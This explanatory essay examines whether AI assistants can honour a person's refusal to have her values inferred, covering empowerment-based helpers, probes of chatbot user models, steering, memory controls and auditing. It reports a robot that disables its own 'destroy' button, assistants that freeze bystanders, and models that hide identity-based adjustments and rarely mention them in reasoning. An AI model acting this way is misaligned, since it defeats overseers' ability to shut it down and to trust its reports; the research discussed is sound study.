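If Ruth can certainly reach any of four rooms, she has 2 bits, as before. If each door opens only half the time, she has 0 bits, because the squares of the four probabilities add up to 1, and the logarithm of 1 is 0. Squaring the probabilities favors options that work reliably. The switchboard scores badly because it achieves nothing on the list. The machine does not estimate which goal Ruth has.

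This moves the assumption about values into the list of goals. Every goal counts equally, so anyone who divides "a comfortable home" into ten goals and leaves "being left alone" as one is judging what matters. Heitzig and Potham hope to take the list from what language models have learned about human goals in general, which would mostly need statistics rather than data about individuals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that a robot could game the choice of goals. Neither paper tests its proposal on people.

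### What a refuser could still mind

The block-moving robot from 2020 comes closest to what people who do not want their values inferred are asking for. It calculated where the person could go, and would have done the same for anyone in that square. Later methods require more information about the person.

| Method | What it uses about the person | What it assumes or learns about goals |
|---|---|---|
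| Du and colleagues, blocks | Position and possible moves | Nothing |
| Du and colleagues, spacecraft | Last 20 control inputs | May learn to guess the landing site |
| *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* | Past actions and what followed them | Learns which states the person tends to reach |
| Ellis and colleagues | The code typed so far | Predicts what the person will type next |
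| Heitzig and Potham | A model of how people act when they have a given goal | A list of possible goals, all weighted equally |

Effective empowerment is the hardest of these for a refuser to accept. A robot that has learned which rooms Ruth goes to, and clears the way to them, has learned much of what an estimate of her goals would contain. According to the paper, the method's predictions can encode which states the person "may want to reach". Ruth could reply that she doesn't object to the robot expecting her in the kitchen, only to it concluding that she values cooking. That position is consistent, but it concedes a lot, because it is easy to infer what someone cares about from a detailed forecast of their behaviour.

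The coding assistant is easier to accept, even though it is instructed to "infer what the human wants" next. It predicts text from the code on the screen and would suggest the same thing to anyone who had typed the same code. It doesn't need to keep any information about the programmer afterwards. Any assistant makes the same kind of inference when it works out what "make it shorter" refers to.

Heitzig and Potham's method also needs predictions, because a machine can't tell whether Ruth would reach a goal unless it has some idea of how she would pursue it. It could base those predictions on how people in general behave. Heitzig and Potham also suggest a middle ground, in which the machine starts with equal weights for all goals and revises them as it watches her. This would make the help better targeted, but the machine would again be learning her values, so a person who refuses that would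 need it not to revise the weights.

Successful help also makes people easier to read. Suppose Ruth is equally likely to want any of four rooms, which makes 2 bits of uncertainty for someone watching her. If the robot's help lets her reach the room she wants 90% of the time, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that an observer who sees where she goes must learn at least 1.37 of those bits on average:

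$$2 - h(0.1) - 0.1 \times \log_2 3 \approx 1.37$$

Here $h(0.1)$, about 0.47, is the uncertainty about whether Ruth got what she wanted. If she always succeeds, the observer learns everything. Anyone who is seen getting what they want reveals something about what it was, so this isn't a fault in the method. But a robot can decline to infer Ruth's goals and still produce a record from which its manufacturer could easily infer them, so she would need the manufacturer to refrain as well.

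One proposed safeguard could make matters worse for people who do not want their values inferred. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues suggest checking a company's records to see how much power its users retain, but the calculation requires information about what each user was trying to do. A company could ask volunteers for this information. If it labelled everyone's goals automatically, it would be inferring them, even if the system it was checking did not.

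### People who want fewer options

Some people are better off with less choice, or prefer it. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives the example of a family who decide to have a child. They will have fewer places to go on holiday, and a machine that maximised their empowerment might try to stop them from having the child. The paper says nobody wants this, but offers no way to prevent it. Someone who asks a friend to hide their cigarettes would have the same problem.

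Heitzig and Potham's measure of power allows for people who find long menus confusing, because it takes mistakes into account and people make more of them when they have more options. Suppose someone gets what she wants 88% of the time from a menu of two, 60% from a menu of six and 28% from a menu of twenty. By the formula above, she has about 0.63 bits of power with two options, 1.11 with six and 0.65 with twenty, so the machine would offer her about six. A machine that maximised empowerment in the original sense would offer as many as it could.

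That helps people who choose badly from long menus, but not those who choose well and would rather not have the option. The smoker needs the cigarettes hidden because they are easy to find. Heitzig and Potham expect their machine to withhold something dangerous if it predicts that the person would probably come to harm with it, because harm reduces what people can do later. The machine would then withhold the cigarettes because of its forecast rather than because the smoker asked.

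Someone might also want to get rid of the robot entirely. In one of Heitzig and Potham's models, a person has one button that pauses the robot and another that destroys it. The robot usually leaves the pause button working, unless its help is too valuable or the person is too likely to press one of the buttons. It usually disables the destroy button, because losing the robot would permanently reduce what the person can achieve. For a refuser who doesn't want such a machine in her house, this is worse than having her values inferred. A designer could put the destroy button beyond the robot's control, but would then be relying on something other than empowerment to protect her.

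### Influence taken from someone else

Helping one person can also reduce another's influence. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) put a user, a bystander and an assistant in 400 randomly generated 25-square grids. The assistant served only the user, and the researchers measured whether the bystander ended up with less influence than when the assistant acted at random.

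| What the assistant could do | Maximised user's empowerment | Inferred user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Each percentage is the share of grids in which the bystander lost influence. In one grid, an assistant that maximised the user's empowerment pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the game. In the last row, the assistant that inferred the user's goal repeatedly froze the bystander, probably because the bystander kept getting in the way. The difference between the two methods was clear only in the last two rows, where the assistant had more power. On this evidence, an assistant that maximises the user's empowerment often harms bystanders, but a capable assistant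 that infers the user's goal harms them more often.

Yang and colleagues then had the assistant maximise the sum of both people's empowerment. This increased the bystander's influence in 52% of the 106 grids where they had been losing it, and made no significant difference in the rest. The user achieved significantly less. The researchers point out that nobody knows how much weight to give each person.

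Heitzig and Potham's measure gives extra weight to whoever has the least power. At one setting, if two people have 1 bit of power each, no gain to one of them can make up for the other losing that bit. This rules out much of what happened in the grids, at least if the machine estimates people's power correctly. To do that, it needs information about what the bystander can do and how she is likely to act. If Ruth refuses an assistant and her neighbour buys one, the neighbour's assistant can avoid blocking Ruth's way only by predicting where she might want to go.

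## Whether a language model can refrain from inferring

The robot that moved blocks ignored people's goals because its designers had left goals out of its calculations. Nobody decides in that way what a language model computes from a message. If Ruth asks a chatbot how to get to Lisbon without flying, it has to process those words to help her, and in doing so it may work out that she cares about the climate. (She may just be afraid of planes.)

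A company could promise her that the model won't infer this, that nobody will store the inference, or that the chatbot won't act on it, for instance by recommending vegetarian restaurants in Lisbon. The company can keep the promise about storage, because storing is a separate step that its software can skip. It can keep the promise about acting some of the time. But a refuser wants the model not to make the inference at all, and it is doubtful that anyone can promise that yet, or could prove it.

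### Reading a model's internal state

While a language model processes text, it turns each fragment into a long list of numbers, its activations. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict something from those numbers. The simplest kind computes

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where $h$ is the list of activations, $w$ and $b$ are numbers learned from examples, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability. If a probe can predict users' ages, the activations contain information about age.

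Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained probes on Llama-2-Chat, an open-weight chatbot. The probes predicted users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status with 94% to 98% accuracy, and the researchers designed a dashboard to show people these predictions as they chatted. Their later paper, *What Kind of User Are You?*, reported similar "user models" in several other open chatbots.

Garg (2026) concludes in *How High Is 0.6?* that those accuracies neither establish nor rule out that the model represents its user. Garg trained a classifier on only the words of the same conversations, and it scored 92% to 98%. The conversations were role-plays written to reveal the user's attributes, so a probe could do well just by detecting obvious clues in the text.

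Inferring facts about users from real conversations is much harder. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) asked Kimi K2.6, a large recent model, to guess seven facts about each user from chats in the 2023 study whose participants Kirk and colleagues later went back to. The model did better than always guessing the most common group on only two of the seven, gender and proficiency in English. Probes on two smaller models usually did only slightly better than guessing. In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a more elaborate decoder, which identified users' gender from a model's activations 61% of the time, compared with 56% when the model was asked directly.

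A model can also guess wrong about a user, and someone who does not want their values inferred would object to that too. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares probes with the model's own opinion of the user instead of the truth. After a real chat, the model answered multiple-choice questions about the user, and the probes were tested on predicting those answers from the model's activations during the chat alone, before any question. Across three models, the probes scored about 0.7 on F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. Probes trained on artificial statements about the user scored at least 0.98 on similar statements but only about 0.4 on real chats, which is a good reason to distrust studies that use artificial statements alone.

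The experiment shows that the model already had the information to make a guess, but not that it had settled on an answer beforehand, because multiple-choice questions force one. Whether having that information counts as inferring is partly a matter of definition, though Ruth's message contains the same information and we wouldn't ordinarily call that an inference.

Saying little doesn't prevent inference either. The forum post *What gives you away* describes a replication of Chen and colleagues' probes in which the writer of a neutral message was classified as male with a probability of 0.94. Adding "dad of three" raised this to 0.996, and "mum of three" lowered it only to 0.50. Each phrase changed the odds by a factor of about 16, but the initial odds already favoured men. That initial skew may come partly from the probe's training rather than from the model. *DAIQ* (2025) audits whether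 models assign a gender or race to people whose questions give no clue to either.

None of these studies measured Schwartz's values. Most of Holmov and colleagues' 13 attributes are demographic, although a few are closer to values, such as how much the user trusts AI. Models that represent gender probably also represent something about what people care about, but the accuracies found in these studies may not carry over to values.

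### Changing the representation

Activations can contain information that has no effect on the answer. To test whether information about the user affects it, researchers alter the activations and leave the user's words unchanged. Holmov and colleagues compressed the information about the user into 128 numbers, changed those, and put the result back into the model. With Llama 3.1 8B, this switched the model's answers about the user to the intended ones 78% of the time, compared with 13% for random changes of the same size. In their illustration, changing the inferred income from middle to low makes the model recommend cheaper travel. So the representation can affect what people are told, at least when researchers alter it.

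Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, studied what happens when a model is not pushed to infer anything about the user. They wrote pairs of conversations that differed only in their cues, such as a mention of Kwanzaa, and ended each with a request for five films. In the conditions where recommendations changed most, larger differences in the model's activations generally went with larger changes in the films, with correlations of up to 0.87. They do not claim that the model had inferred anyone's race. Someone who mentions Kwanzaa may get related films because the subject came up.

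That alternative explanation is serious. Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues added questions about salaries to real conversations and compared the advice. Average recommendations differed by at most about $570 between demographic groups, but recommendations in individual conversations differed by as much as $20,000. The topic of the earlier conversation predicted the advice better than the user's characteristics did. If Ruth has been talking about travel, her salary advice may differ from that given to someone who has been talking about job hunting, even if the model has inferred nothing about either of them.

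This makes it hard to say what a promise not to act on inferences would cover. A company could guarantee that it kept such a promise only if its model gave Ruth the same answer it would give a stranger who sent the same message. The model then couldn't use what Ruth said two minutes earlier, even though she probably wants it to.

### What the available measures stop

| Measure | Forming the inference | Storing it | Acting on it |
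|---|---|---|---|
| Telling the model not to infer | No evidence that it stops this | Doesn't stop it | Sometimes reduces it |
| Switching memory off | Doesn't stop it | Stops new entries | Stops it between chats, not within one |
| Deleting stored entries | Doesn't stop it | Removes those entries | Stops it if no other copy or source remains |
| Suppressing an internal representation | Unknown | Doesn't stop it | Reduces it for some models and attributes |
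| Rewriting the message first | Stops what depended on the removed clues | The same | The same |
| Running the model on one's own device | Doesn't stop it | Keeps it from the company | Doesn't stop it |

Telling the model not to infer is the easiest measure to try. Yan and colleagues instructed models to ignore demographics and measured how far the recommended films shifted away from those the cues had suggested. With Qwen3-8B, the instruction helped a little every time. With Mistral-7B, it made things slightly worse for one of the two attributes in each combination they tested. Because the changes were small, it is more accurate to say that Mistral ignored the instruction than that the instruction backfired.

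Models don't reliably keep to plain facts about the user either. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) tested this with simulated conversations in which users stated their gender and then asked about hobbies that people associate with another gender. When a man talked about designing clothes, the model could come to represent him as a woman in its activations, and sometimes answer him as if he were one. A model that doesn't keep to a user's stated gender for six rounds of conversation may also fail to follow a request not to infer the user's values.

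### Memory settings and deletion

ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all have memory features. ChatGPT's users can switch memory off, delete what it has stored, and correct the summary of what it remembers. These controls affect what carries over from one chat to another, but they don't limit what ChatGPT infers during a chat.

Switching memory off still helps. In a new chat with no memory or other information about the user, the model has only her message to go on, which is close to what the student who rejected ChatGPT's memory wanted. But people may think they have this when they don't. Several of the people Zhang and colleagues interviewed believed that memory never lasted beyond one dialogue, and one didn't know whether ChatGPT had a memory at all. Someone who believes that a new chat clears everything has no reason to look for the setting that turns memory off.

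The model can also get information by other routes. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, keeps files that accumulate facts about its user. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues found in *User awareness in frontier models* that the version they tested also gave the model the email address of anyone logged in to an Anthropic account. Deleting the files would not remove the address, and the model could sometimes recall a well-known person's published work from their address.

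Deleting a saved memory is too late for someone who did not want the inference made at all. It is also tedious, since people with saved memories in the ChatGPT study had about 32 entries each on average. If the old chats remain, software that summarises them in the background may draw the same conclusion again. The Columbia Journalism Review reports that recent research found users have less control over what chatbots store than companies have promised.

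### Suppressing an internal representation

Researchers can also interfere with the activations directly. Yan and colleagues averaged the difference that a cue made to the activations, which gave them a direction $v$, and then changed the activations $h$ as the model wrote its answer:

$$h' = h - \alpha\,(v \cdot h)\,v$$

With $\alpha = 1$, this deletes whatever part of $h$ lies along $v$, and larger values subtract more. In the best case, suppressing the gender direction in Mistral reduced the share of films with a gender stereotype by 0.169, or nearly one film in a list of five, and left racial stereotypes almost unchanged. The targeted stereotypes fell significantly in seven of the 18 combinations of model and attribute, and the other attribute stayed as it was in only three of those seven. With Qwen3-8B, suppressing race reduced age-related recommendations by nearly as much. Similarly,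 when Holmov and colleagues edited one attribute, their edits also changed the model's answers about other attributes 37% of the time.

The strength of the intervention matters to a refuser. In Yan and colleagues' comparison, which used $\alpha = 5$, suppression did up to nine times as well as the written instruction on Qwen3-8B. At that setting the formula reverses the signal and makes it four times as large rather than deleting it, so the films change but the information is still there. They did not test whether a probe could still read the attribute afterwards, and they acknowledge that their measures can't distinguish removing the attribute from concealing it.

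*Reading Between the Prompts* came closer to testing what a refuser would want. Its probes had a "no information" category for users who had said nothing about themselves. Neplenbroek and colleagues succeeded in steering a model towards the identity a user had stated, but had less success steering it towards "no information". It seems to be easier to change a model's conclusion about a person than to remove it.

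Suppressing an attribute also requires finding the direction that represents it in the model, which takes examples of people who differ on that attribute. A company that wanted to suppress all 19 of Schwartz's values would first have to learn how its model represents each one. Ruth might accept this, since the research could use volunteers, but it would give the company a very good tool for inferring everyone else's values. Some adaptation is also worth keeping, since, as Yan and colleagues point out, a child who asks for films should probably get children's films.

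### Rewriting messages and running the model at home

A model can't infer anything from clues it never receives. Dash and colleagues trained open models to spot what ChatGPT might conclude from a message and to suggest a version without the clue. In their tests, more than 94% of the rewritten messages kept the sensitive information from being attributed to the user while preserving roughly the same meaning. Of the six measures, only this one can prevent the chatbot from forming an inference, though it does so by withholding evidence rather than by getting anyone to respect a refusal.

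It has two weaknesses. First, the researchers' imitation of ChatGPT's memory produced entries only about 60% similar in meaning to the real ones, so software built around it could miss clues that ChatGPT would pick up. Second, some clues are essential to the request. Ruth can hide her reason for not flying, but she has to say that she won't fly or she will get a list of flights.

The rewriting software also has to infer what her message reveals before removing it. If it runs on a company's server, she has changed only which machine draws conclusions about her. She may mind less if the software runs on her own computer and forgets the message afterwards, but a strict refuser would still object.

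Running the whole chatbot at home doesn't stop the inference either. The models in which Holmov and colleagues found representations of the user have seven or eight billion parameters, small enough to run on a good laptop, and a model doesn't process Ruth's words any differently because the laptop is hers. Companies that release models for people's own devices can truthfully say that the conversation never leaves the machine, which removes most worries about advertisers and leaks. Ruth also gains control over everything that happens after the inference. She can delete the files herself, and she, or someone she trusts, can examine the activations.

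### How a refuser could check

Ruth can't do that with a company's chatbot. Asking it whether it has inferred her values would tell her little. *Reading Between the Prompts* cites earlier research in which models that had adjusted their answers to a user's apparent identity did not disclose this when asked. In its own tests, some models declined to state facts about the user that their activations still contained.

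Many chatbots write out some reasoning before they answer, and an inspector could search it for remarks about the user. Zhong and colleagues told Claude models that the user was one of 280 people, some of them well known, and found that the models behaved a little differently with prominent AI researchers. Claude Sonnet 5 was less confident with them that it would do what it had just said it would. The reasoning mentioned who the user was in only 0.84% of 14,066 runs, though the researchers could see only summaries of it, which may have left out some mentions. But in a comparison of 24 models from several companies, most of the newer models mentioned the user's identity less often, and the differences in behaviour persisted. Reasoning that doesn't mention Ruth's values is therefore poor evidence that they didn't affect the answer.

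She could ask the company for its records, which is how the Austrian lawyer discovered his party label. This tests the promise about storage, but it can't reveal an inference that the model made during a conversation and didn't keep afterward.

She could also test the chatbot's behaviour. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) shows that an outsider can work out what an assistant has retained about someone without seeing its records, by observing its choices and asking follow-up questions when an answer has several possible explanations. The paper presents this as a privacy risk, but an auditor could use it as a check. To avoid investigating anyone's real values, the auditor could open an account for an invented person, hint that this person loves nature, refuse inference, and see whether later recommendations favour national parks.

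If they do, the company has broken its promise. If they don't, the result is harder to interpret. Suppose a hidden profile visibly changes one answer in 20. An auditor who asked 50 independent questions would see no change at all about 8% of the time:

$$0.95^{50} \approx 0.08$$

More questions would solve that, but no number of questions would detect a profile that the company keeps and uses only for something else.

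An auditor with access to the model itself could run probes, but would then face Garg's problem. If Ruth has written that she won't fly because of the climate, a probe will find her concern for the climate in the activations. Her sentence already expresses that concern, so finding it doesn't show that the model inferred anything more. The auditor would have to show that the activations predict her values better than her words do, and even then the model might not be using the information. If the probe predicted her values poorly, that wouldn't show that the model had inferred nothing, since a better probe might succeed.

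An auditor can check fairly well whether a company stores conclusions about a person's values, and can sometimes catch a chatbot acting on them, but no available test can certify that the model formed no such conclusions. A company that wants to be honest with people who don't want their values inferred should therefore promise not to build or keep a profile of them, and avoid saying that its model "does not infer".

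### What the company has to remember

To honour a refusal, the company needs to record only which account it applies to, what the person refused and when. The record shouldn't include a reason, since the company would learn more from "refuses because of her union work" than from most inferences.

Where the company records a refusal matters more than how long the record is. If it saves "User dislikes being profiled" as a memory, every new chat will begin by giving the model a fact about Ruth, and refusing can be evidence of a person's other views, as it was in the town with the street cameras. A written instruction not to infer has the same drawback. If the refusal is instead a setting that ordinary software checks before it builds a profile, the company can avoid storing a profile without including the refusal in the model's input. Changing the model's answers requires either including the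 refusal in its input or altering its activations whenever the setting is on, and no company is known to offer customers the second option.

A company could avoid keeping a list of refusers by building profiles only for people who ask for one. It would then need to record only who had accepted, and its records would not distinguish Ruth from people who had never opened the settings. If the company builds profiles by default and Ruth tells it to delete everything it holds about her, full compliance will delete her refusal too, and the company may start a new profile the next time she logs in.
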